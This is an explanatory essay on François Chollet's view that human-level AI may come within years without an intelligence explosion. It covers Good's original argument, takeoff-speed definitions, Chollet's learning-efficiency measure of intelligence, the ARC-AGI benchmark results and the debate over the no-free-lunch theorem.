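# Accepting near-term human-level AI while denying an intelligence explosion

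## What the position claims

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems ever faster and end up far above human ability. Many researchers who expect human-level AI soon (AI that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks people can) also expect it to start such a process, or fear that it might. In late September, Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that automating AI research could trigger an explosion and had urged governments to act. At about the same time, the futurist Ramez Naam argued the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Some sceptics still think human-level AI is close.

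François Chollet is a software engineer and AI researcher who created Keras, a popular library for building deep-learning systems. In 2019 he created ARC-AGI, a test made of novel puzzles that are easy for people and were hard for AI. He also co-founded the ARC Prize and a laboratory called Ndea. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Ndea aims to build AI that improves through experience.

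Chollet claims that human-level AI will probably arrive within years, and that it will not then rapidly redesign itself, generation after generation, into something far beyond people. Someone can hold either claim without the other, and for years he held only the second.

### What an explosion would be

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had served as chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates it to 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person in "all the intellectual activities". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better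 machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wanted this to happen, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He thought the first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

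Good's "unquestionably" is too strong for his argument. Even if a machine can design a better one, we don't know how much better the new one will be or how long the next round will take. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI with an ability of 100 designs a successor with an ability of 110. If each generation is 10% better than the last, the sequence runs 110, 121, 133 and grows without limit, and if better designers also finish sooner, the growth speeds up. But if each gain is only half the previous one, the sequence runs 110, 115, 117.5 and never passes 120, so there is no intelligence explosion even though every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed.

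Both sequences are cases of recursive self-improvement, which means only that AI contributes to the design of its successors, whether or not the process accelerates. When Lex Fridman asked Chollet why an explosion was not possible, in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he replied that people can certainly accelerate any problem-solving process, and that recursive improvement is "absolutely a real thing". But he said the result is "typically not explosion", because improving one part of a system turns another part into a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits the gain from improving the rest. AI now writes code for AI laboratories, but this does not by itself refute him. Refuting him would take evidence that the gains lead to further and faster gains.

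Very fast progress can also happen without self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a long-standing proponent of the explosion hypothesis, made this point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His example was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch and reached a level far above human Go players in three days of playing against itself, without any AI redesigning another. By then, Yudkowsky preferred to ask about "capability gain" in general, meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation, and he treated recursive self-improvement as one factor in that question.

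Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. It is a level of ability, whereas an intelligence explosion is a process. *State of play of AI progress*, a post about brakes on an explosion, takes a popular description from Wikipedia that combines the two, with cycles of self-improvement that culminate in a superintelligence. An explosion would produce superintelligence quickly, but decades of ordinary research might produce it too, so a person who denies the explosion can still accept that superintelligence may eventually arrive.

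### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to far superhuman AI. The word refers to how long the passage takes, whereas "explosion" also specifies what drives it. Writers disagree widely about what counts as fast. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days, as Kokotajlo recounts in a page for the research group AI Impacts. A coarser division is enough for Chollet's claim. A fast takeoff lasts from days to about a year, and a gradual one lasts many years.

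Timing a takeoff this way requires deciding when AI became human-level and when it became far superhuman, and neither line is sharp. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to look at world output instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on.) A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the rate of recent decades, a doubling takes more than 23 years. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic boom in history. It is slow only compared with a jump from ordinary growth to a one-year doubling with hardly anything in between.

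To check how unusual such a jump would be, Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output back to prehistory for any period in which output doubled without ever having doubled before within four times as long. He found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years but had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. A second case, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, is likely but less certain because the records are thin. It roughly coincides with the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. By this measure, a fast takeoff would have no precedent in the past five thousand years. That is some reason to doubt one will happen, but a weak reason if AI differs from earlier technologies in the way Good supposed.

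World output is a poor measure of some takeoff scenarios, however. In a discussion of Christiano's text, Yudkowsky objected that he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds. Economic statistics would never record such a takeoff. Conversely, a gradual takeoff can look sudden. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives the example of an economy with a small AI-driven part that grows ever faster. For a long time, this part is too small to noticeably affect total output. When it overtakes the rest of the economy, total output jumps, even though the technology improved steadily throughout.

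Smooth progress can also be fast. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* summarises a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimates that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that it will become significantly superhuman within another year. People used to call forecasts like this slow because they contain no sudden jump, but going from human-level to significantly superhuman AI in a year is a fast takeoff by ordinary standards.

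Chollet denies more than Christiano does. Christiano expects a slow takeoff in which AI improves AI, at first weakly and then strongly, and growth reaches rates that no economy has ever sustained. Chollet wrote in 2017 that the expansion of intelligence was already under way at the level of civilisation and would continue in the age of AI at "a roughly linear pace". On that view there is no takeoff, fast or slow, so not everyone who expects a slow takeoff shares his position.

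### Four combinations of views

Since the date claim and the no-explosion claim answer different questions, people can combine them in four ways, and each combination has had defenders.

| | Expects an intelligence explosion | Denies an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-level AI is near** | The authors of *AI 2027* | Chollet since 2025 |
| **Human-level AI is distant, or has no near date** | Bostrom in 2014 | Chollet in 2017 |

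Kokotajlo and several co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Their beliefs in near-term human-level AI and in an intelligence explosion support each other. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* retells their argument that language models don't need to improve steadily at everything to reach superintelligence. They only need to keep improving at the abilities that matter for an intelligence explosion, and their other abilities can catch up later. The expected explosion is therefore part of the reason for the early date. The two beliefs don't have to go together, though. Bostrom took the possibility of an explosion seriously enough to write a book about it, but did not commit himself to human-level AI arriving soon.

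*AI 2027* arrives at a near date for human-level AI through a mechanism that Chollet rejects, so his date has to rest on other evidence. He brought it much closer after OpenAI's model o3 did well on ARC-AGI.

Chollet denied an intelligence explosion long before he gave a near date for human-level AI. In *The Singularity Is Not Coming*, an August 2012 essay listed on his website, he argued that science had advanced at a linear pace despite exponentially growing investment. In July 2017, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning*, he judged that the field was "still very far from human-level AI". His main essay against the explosion followed that November. In it he imagined superhuman AIs "developed collectively over centuries" and said they would be no more able than a single human to develop AI greater than themselves. He accepted that superhuman AI might eventually exist, but denied that one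 such system could do alone what had taken a civilisation to do.

So the 2017 essay does not contain the position that people now associate with Chollet. His revised date does not strictly contradict the essay, because the date is for human-level AI and the essay's timescale of centuries is for superhuman AI. He could consistently expect the first within years and the second much later. In 2017, a reader could agree that no explosion would follow human-level AI and still think the claim would matter little in their lifetime. If human-level AI is only a few years away, events may soon test the claim. The table places Chollet in the upper right cell mainly because he still lists the essay on his site and has made newer statements about dates, and less because of any new defence of the denial.

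### The 2017 essay

Chollet's essay has circulated under two titles. He gives it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, dated 27 November 2017, but Yudkowsky, replying on 6 December, called it "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Boaz (2017) used the same word three days later in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, as did Mind Matters (2018) the following November. These dates suggest, but do not prove, that "impossibility" came first and Chollet later softened it. "Implausibility" suits his conclusion better, because he wrote that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress "in practice" and that "empirically" they tend towards linear or S-shaped improvement. Such generalisations from experience could make an explosion unlikely without making it impossible.

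He argued against the "seed AI" scenario, in which a first system slightly better than people at general problem-solving designs better AIs and quickly surpasses human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, agreed that this was roughly what he meant by it.

Chollet argued against seed AI from three premises. First, intelligence depends on its environment: a mind develops with a particular body, upbringing and set of problems, so improving the brain alone cannot raise its abilities without limit. Second, most human intelligence sits outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, and AI is a product of this accumulated culture, in which individual brains play a minor part. Third, self-improving systems slow down because bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions from their surroundings absorb the gains. His main example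 was science, which he thought had progressed linearly while the resources going into it grew exponentially. If the first two premises are right, a brilliant machine on its own would achieve little. The third applies even to a machine that can draw on the whole of civilisation.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay almost line by line, but he tested only whether its arguments were valid and did not try to make the whole case for an explosion. He noted that an invalid argument is bad even if its conclusion is true, so a reader who is sure that no explosion will happen still has reason to reject the premises that fail. Likewise, if all three premises failed, Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow would still need an argument.

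## Human-level AI as Chollet defines it, and why his date moved

Chollet's dates are for AI that can learn new tasks as efficiently as people do, whatever it already knows. The AI industry often uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do most paid work. A company might build such a system by training it for one occupation after another, but Chollet would not count that as human-level. He adopted his standard in 2019, two years after his essay against the intelligence explosion, and his forecasts moved when AI models began to do well on tests he had built around it.

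### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a machine's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence, because developers can give it that skill through built-in knowledge or training data. With enough of either, a program can play chess at any level and still be unable to learn anything else. People, however, aren't born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using a general ability to learn that would have worked on many other things too. The Decoder reports that in 2025 he compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

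He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much relevant practice it had. In simplified form, his formula is:

> intelligence = average over tasks of: value × expected [ skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

The terms mean the following:

- **Tasks** are the tasks in some chosen range. To compare a machine with people, the range should be the tasks that people can learn.
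- **Value** is a weight for how much each task matters. Whoever does the measuring has to choose it.
- **Skill** is the level of performance that counts as solving the task.
- **Expected** means averaged over the different courses of training the system might go through. A course that doesn't bring the system up to the required skill adds nothing, so a system that learns a task only some of the time scores lower.
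- **Generalisation difficulty** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the final test goes beyond what the system met in training.
- **Priors** are the relevant knowledge the system had before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training. Repeating what it has already absorbed doesn't count.

Chollet measures generalisation difficulty, priors and experience against the length of the shortest computer program that solves the task. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long, and someone with the untrained system and the shortest program that fits the training examples would need another 400 bits to arrive at the solution. The generalisation difficulty is then 0.4. Chollet describes this as the fraction that the training "explained", but his formula gives the fraction left unexplained. If the untrained system alone saves 200 of the 1,000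 bits, its priors are 0.2. With value and skill both set to 1, a system that learns the task from 300 bits of experience scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8, and one that needs 600 bits scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. The first system is more intelligent because it reaches the same skill with less experience.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. Chollet offered the formula as a target for researchers to approximate and did not claim it was the one true definition of intelligence. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole everyday notion reduces to it. That doubt seems right, but it does not weaken his forecast much. A forecast needs a definition clear enough for people to tell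 later whether it came true, and "learns as efficiently as a person" is clearer than most. The doubt does mean that Chollet's date and an AI company's date may refer to different events.

The definition also leaves out the computing power, time and energy that a system uses, which matter for an intelligence explosion. Chollet considered including them, but he kept to the efficient use of information because he thought it the most useful guide for research at the time. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person, but ran a hundred times faster and in thousands of copies, would therefore be no more intelligent than a person by his formula, even though it could do far more work in a year.

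### The puzzles

Chollet made ARC-AGI, at first called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, as a practical stand-in for the formula. The original version had 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 for private evaluation. In each puzzle, the solver sees about three pairs of grids made of coloured cells. Each pair is an input and the output that an unstated rule makes from it. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw the output grid from scratch, which includes working out its height and width. Every cell must be correct, and the original rules allowed three attempts.

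In one puzzle, each input contains a red object and a blue object with a gap between them. In the output, the red object has moved towards the blue one until they touch. The solver isn't told the rule and has to see the coloured cells as two objects, notice which one moves and in what direction, and realise that contact stops it. Another puzzle requires the solver to count the objects in a grid and pick the most common kind.

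The design is meant to hold most of the formula constant. The puzzles use only ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which some developmental psychologists think people are born with or develop very early. People and machines should therefore start with similar priors. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits experience, and each has its own rule, so remembering old solutions should not help much. If all this works, the score reflects how well the solver learns. It works less well if a developer trains a model on large numbers of similar puzzles, because the model then brings more relevant knowledge than a person does. Chollet tried to prevent this by making most of the puzzles by hand and keeping some private.

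He reported that typical people could solve most of the evaluation puzzles without practice, and that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle. The language model GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024, although language models had become much larger and more knowledgeable in those four years.

### The o3 result

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on 100 puzzles that were not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3-preview scored 75.7% with 6 samples, or separate runs, per puzzle. It scored 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times the computing power. By ARC Prize's later estimate, a puzzle cost about $26 with 6 samples and $4,560 with 1,024 samples, while a person would do it for about $5.

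The larger run shows that o3-preview could solve more puzzles with more computing power, but the gain was only about 12 percentage points, which was small for the amount of computing power added. The formula does not include this expense, but from then on ARC Prize required a measure of cost alongside every reported score.

OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. Chollet's 2019 rules allowed this, since they assumed that test-takers would have access to the training puzzles, and the test puzzles were different. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the jump came from practice with the format. Still, practice alone probably doesn't explain most of it. The training puzzles had been public since 2019, and ARC Prize wrote that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not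 have produced such results.

Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He said that earlier language models store a huge number of small procedures, fetch the one that best fits a prompt and apply it. Such models can be very skilled at familiar tasks, but they cannot build a new procedure for an unfamiliar one. He thought o3 could, apparently by generating many possible chains of thought, which are step-by-step instructions in ordinary language, and searching among them for one that solved the puzzle. He described this as a search over programs, with English in place of computer code. OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, and Chollet said he was speculating about the details.

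Chollet did not think o3 was human-level. It still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. It also wrote its programs in natural language, so it needed another model to judge them. If they had been computer code, it could have run them and checked the results. And it depended on examples of reasoning that human experts had written or labelled, so it could not teach itself the way a game-playing program can by playing against itself. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI.

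The score was also less impressive than it looked because the first ARC-AGI was easier to beat than its reputation suggested. Brute-force search had solved up to half of the puzzles years earlier, and a combination of low-compute entries to a public competition had reached 81% on the private set. In January 2025 Chollet wrote, in a comment that Willison also preserved, that passing the test showed only "non-zero fluid intelligence" (the ability to handle unfamiliar problems), not how close a system was to human intelligence.

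The next version of the test supported this. Chollet had guessed that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a lot of computing power. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 3%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, while people averaged 60%. But OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the one ARC Prize had tested in December, and the 3% comes from a medium setting. At the high setting, the model failed to respond or ran out of time on most puzzles. So nobody knows how well the expensive December version would have done on ARC-AGI-2.

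### From ten years to five

Chollet had estimated that human-level AI was about ten years away. In August 2025 he shortened his estimate to about five years, citing test-time adaptation, a model's ability to work out a new task while solving it instead of recalling a stored solution.

Given his definition, this is a sensible reason to change his date. If intelligence is the ability to learn new things efficiently, a model that only recalls what it knows has made little progress toward human-level AI, however much it knows. He could not extrapolate from the rise from 0% to 5% in four years, because someone first had to find a new idea, and nobody could predict when that would happen. After o3 the idea existed, and much of the remaining work was to make it stronger and cheaper.

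His earlier doubts were about language models that could not adapt in this way. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in 2024, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing money and attention to such models. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents this as a belief Chollet still holds, although it dates from before he changed his forecast. After o3, he wrote that further progress would depend on new ideas, and he did not conclude that larger models would now be enough. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize still thought that AGI would need new ideas. His five-year forecast therefore includes time for discoveries that nobody had yet made.

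In March 2026 he put the date at 2030 or the early 2030s. This was the same as his August 2025 forecast of five years, or slightly later. His only large change was from ten years to five.

### GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. ddxgz notes in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that AI models had by then almost saturated ARC-AGI-2, less than a year after the released o3 scored about 3% on it. The new test replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then win.

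People could finish all the games. The best AI model at launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. For each level, the test divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the player needs, then squares the result, so the scores are not percentages of games won. If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI gets 1% for that level. A player that beats the human gets no extra credit, and later levels count for more.

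This is closer to the 2019 definition than the old puzzles were, because every action in an unknown game counts as experience. A system that tries everything may eventually win, but only after a lot of experience.

Before any model had done well on the test, Chollet told an interviewer that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores rose within months, from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in the spring to 7.8% for its successor GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

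Astra also has a much higher score of 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses that the foundation used. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes down. The provider adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long histories.

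With the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. With the provider adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. This suggests that Astra did worse in the standard harness mostly because it lost memory, not because it couldn't work out the games. OpenAI had found something similar in July. According to El País' *GPT-6 Astra de OpenAI*, changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

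The harness explains only part of the improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that early coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, two scores from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large jump between two models from the same company.

ARC Prize also compared Astra's play with that of about 500 members of the public. Using the provider adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The median is a lower standard than the one The Decoder described at launch, the second-best of ten first-time players. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could win the games, but it acknowledged that this was wrong for the best models. Once those models understood how a game worked,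 they generally played it about as efficiently as people.

That is a strong result by Chollet's own definition, but the comparison counts only what Astra learned from playing, not what it had already learned in training. His formula puts both in the denominator. Irrelevant knowledge would hardly count against Astra, but experience with similar games would, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of that it had.

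In another setup, Astra could write and run its own code. It built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. This kind of testing was one of the things Chollet had found missing in o3, which wrote its programs in English and could not run them. But ARC Prize warned that these runs measured the model together with its tools, and that the human players had no such tools.

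OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought the company had reached AGI, but ARC Prize did not agree. It called Astra a "step-function change" in what the leading models can do but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call it AGI. The foundation had already said at launch that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, and Chollet had said the same about the first ARC-AGI.

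Chollet changed his forecast again. He found progress twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his date for AGI forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese article based on a report in The Decoder. The article gives no new date, so his last known date is still "2030 or the early 2030s". If he halved the time that remained in March 2026, the new date would be 2028 or 2029, but he may have meant a smaller change.

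### His view of an explosion since o3

Chollet has said very little on record about an intelligence explosion since December 2024. His denial in the Fridman interview on AI Podcast and the 2017 essay both predate o3. He has explained several times why he changed his date for human-level AI, but he has not published a comparable account of whether the same evidence changed his mind about what happens after it arrives.

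Two texts come close to the subject. In his announcement of the o3 result, Chollet noted that o3 couldn't learn to produce and judge its own reasoning without human-made examples. This limits how far such a system could improve itself, but he presented it as a weakness of one model, not a permanent barrier. The other text is ARC Prize's September post about Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication. In it, the foundation said it was looking into how future tests could evaluate recursive self-improvement. This suggests that the people around him think such improvement is now worth measuring. It doesn't show that he has come to expect an explosion, because he already accepted that recursive self-improvement is real.

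Such a test would differ from the earlier ARC-AGI tests, which have always used tasks that ordinary people find easy. Ordinary people cannot improve an AI system, so a model could be human-level by Chollet's standard and still be a poor AI researcher. A model could also become an excellent AI researcher before it could learn everything that people can, in which case any acceleration might begin before the date he is forecasting.

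The results that led Chollet to change his date don't settle whether improvement would accelerate. A score that stops at 100% must flatten out eventually, so the levelling-off at the top of ARC-AGI-3 isn't evidence for his view that progress slows down. The rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months isn't evidence for an explosion either, because the scores don't measure how much of the work AI did and how much people did. The results do show that Chollet underestimated how fast AI would improve, by a factor of two according to him. That is a reason to be less confident in his other judgements about the pace of AI, including his expectation that it will stay roughly steady after human-level AI arrives.

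His definition gives some support to the denial. If intelligence is efficiency in using information, it has a natural limit, because no learner can get more out of an experience than the experience contains. Chollet's 2019 paper already includes the idea of a best possible learner, since he measures experience by what an "optimally intelligent" system could learn from it. A system close to that limit could not keep making itself much more intelligent in his sense. But he did not show in the paper how close people are to the limit, and if they are far below it, AI could still become much more intelligent than they are. A system at the limit could also keep getting faster, multiplying and collecting more experience, none of which would raise its intelligence under his formula. So the definition might rule out endless growth in intelligence as he measures it without ruling out rapid growth in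 what AI can do.

### Ndea's aim

The goals of Chollet's own company, Ndea, might seem to conflict with his denial of an intelligence explosion. According to The Decoder, Ndea hopes to build AI that improves through experience, is as flexible as a human programmer, and speeds up science. Some people make the stronger claim that Ndea aims to remove humans entirely from the improvement loop, but The Decoder does not report that aim, and it remains unconfirmed.

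Even if it is true, it need not contradict him, because taking humans out of the loop would not necessarily start an explosion. Suppose that one round of improving an AI system takes ten weeks, four for people to think and six for computers to run experiments. If AI did all the thinking instantly, a round would take six weeks, and progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. After that, cleverer thinking would save no more time unless the experiments also became shorter or fewer. Someone can want to remove humans from the loop for that gain and still not expect an explosion. People who do expect one would answer that the AI would soon find ways to run fewer or faster experiments, and this example can't rule that out.

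The aim of speeding up science is harder to reconcile with his writing. If science advances at a steady pace however fast its resources grow, as he argued in 2012 and 2017, many artificial scientists should help no more than the many additional human scientists did. Chollet could say that AI is different from more scientists, but then the history of science is a weaker guide to what AI will do when it works on AI. Or he could say that science needs ever more effort just to keep up its pace, and that AI can provide this effort when there are no longer enough people. That would preserve his argument against an explosion, but Ndea would then be keeping science from slowing down, a more modest goal than speeding it up.

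## The argument that intelligence depends on its environment

The first premise of Chollet's 2017 essay is about the machine that would start an explosion. If the premise is right, a slightly superhuman AI could keep rewriting its own software and gain little, because software is only one of the things that make a system intelligent. In the passages that MIRI's reply quotes, the argument has four steps:

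1. No problem-solving method is general. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no method beats random chance across all possible problems, so intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem.
2. Real minds are specialised. An octopus's intelligence suits the life of an octopus and a person's suits the life of a person. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days.
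3. Exceptionally intelligent people do not gain exceptional power in proportion, so something other than their brains must be holding them back.
4. A better brain alone therefore gains little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't raise the output of a factory. The body, the senses and the surroundings would have to improve along with it.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem is correct, but it is much narrower than the use Chollet made of it. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a program that searches for the best of a finite number of options. Each option has a hidden value from a finite list, and a "problem" is one complete assignment of values to options. A search method examines one new option at a time and uses the values it has seen so far to choose the next. They proved that for any two methods a₁ and a₂, any number of looks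 m and any sequence of values d,

> Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here P is the probability that a method produces the sequence of values d in its first m evaluations of problem f, and the sum runs over every possible problem. So if all problems are equally likely, every method has the same chance of producing any given sequence, and therefore the same average success under any measure based on those values.

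For example, suppose three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1 by opening two of them. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. One method always opens the left box and then the middle one. Another opens the left box, then the right one if the left held a 0 and the middle one if it held a 1. Both succeed in six of the eight cases, and so does any other method, because the content of one box carries no information about the others.

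Averaged over all possible problems, a method that walks downhill finds the highest peak as quickly as one that walks uphill. A method that beats random search on some problems must do worse, on average, on the rest. The theorem compares methods by how many new options they check and ignores computing time.

Everything depends on treating all problems as equally likely. Yudkowsky, in his reply for MIRI, showed how much by means of Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives this probability that the next toss will be heads:

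> (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

Before any tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails, it gives 5/6. This is exactly right if every possible bias is equally common among coins, because coins that have just landed heads four times will then land heads on the next toss five times out of six. Someone who bets on heads for that toss will win 83% of the time, and someone who guesses at random will win 50%.

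Now suppose that all sequences of five tosses are equally likely. Of the 32 sequences, two begin with four heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails. A bet on heads wins half the time, so the rule does no better than guessing, and the 5/6 probability it gives heads is too high. In such a world, even after a thousand heads in a row, the next toss would still be 50-50, and nobody could learn from experience.

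We don't live in that world, so Yudkowsky concluded that the theorem has no bearing on what an AI could do in ours, where some methods are more general than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule works for a coin with any fixed bias, and after a couple of hundred tosses it does about as well on the 73% coin as the rule made for it. A person is more general still. If a sequence keeps repeating one head and two tails, a person soon predicts every toss, while Laplace's rule only settles on a one-third chance of heads. A method that could find any pattern a short computer program can produce would be more general than a person, although no real computer could run such a method in full. None of these methods does best on every conceivable sequence, but some can find more of the patterns that occur in our world than others, and the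 theorem doesn't show that people can find the most.

In *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and said that using it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". He found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay, but nothing close to a proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the near-certainty of Ray Kurzweil, a futurist who predicts one.

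Calling the theorem "trivial" may understate its importance. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, a commentary on the 1997 paper, call its bounds "iron-clad" and suggest that many papers would never appear if their authors had to explain how they got around them. But Wolpert and Macready themselves wrote that the problems people work on are certainly not all equally likely. They also warned that the existence of patterns in the world doesn't justify any particular method, because a method has to reflect those specific patterns. This helps Chollet a little, since it means an AI needs assumptions that suit our world. People got many of theirs from evolution, and an AI can get them from its designers and its training data. Needing such assumptions doesn't limit how good an AI can become once it has them.

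### The brain in the octopus

Chollet's case that minds are specialised does not depend on the theorem. He wrote that the human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head, and that it needs these expectations to start controlling the body. He doubted that a newly created human brain in an octopus's body on the sea floor would even learn to use its eight limbs.

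Nobody has tried this, and Yudkowsky accepted in MIRI's reply that the part of the brain that controls movement might be that rigid. It might resemble the rule that always gives heads 73% and never learns. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails. That learner also starts at 73%, but its strong built-in expectation only slows its learning. If the true figure is 7%, its estimate falls to about 13% after a thousand more tosses and to about 8% after ten thousand.

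Some evidence suggests that brains are adaptable. In *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter mentioned experiments in which gene therapy on the eyes of adult monkeys let them see an additional colour, which they learned to use. The commenter also wrote that brains can learn to use added direction sensors. An extra sense is a much smaller change than a whole new body, so these results only make Chollet's guess less certain.

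Even if he guessed right, people can control things their brains did not evolve to control, such as cars and aeroplanes. They could probably learn to steer an eight-armed robot from a console. They could also train a separate program to move its arms. An AI that was redesigning itself could similarly write whatever controller a new body required.

People have also walked on the Moon, which no octopus could do. They worked out how to take the air and warmth they needed to a place where nothing had prepared them to live. One could say that the astronauts therefore never really left the human environment, but working out how to take it with them is the kind of generality that matters for an intelligence explosion. A mind can have that generality and still be helpless in a universe without any patterns.

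Another commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* observed that if human intelligence is specialised in being human, then a self-improving AI is specialised in being a self-improving AI. Being specialised in this sense gives no reason to expect the AI to be weak.

### Very intelligent people

The step about very intelligent people is an empirical claim. Chollet wrote that if the brain were the main determinant of problem-solving ability, people with IQs far outside the normal range would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. Since they don't, he concluded that their brains are not what limits them. In AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he gave the example of Einstein. He said Einstein achieved what he did because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained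 a patent clerk. Chollet said many people alive today are probably as gifted, but nobody can tell because they have never met such a problem.

Aaronson answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* asked how many of the millions of people with IQs above 150 have won a Nobel Prize or a similar honour. Another replied that Bill Gates and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, had very high test scores. Neither these examples nor Aaronson's can show how often ability leads to success, because the people were picked for having succeeded. The question about prizes is misleading too, because there are so few prizes to win.

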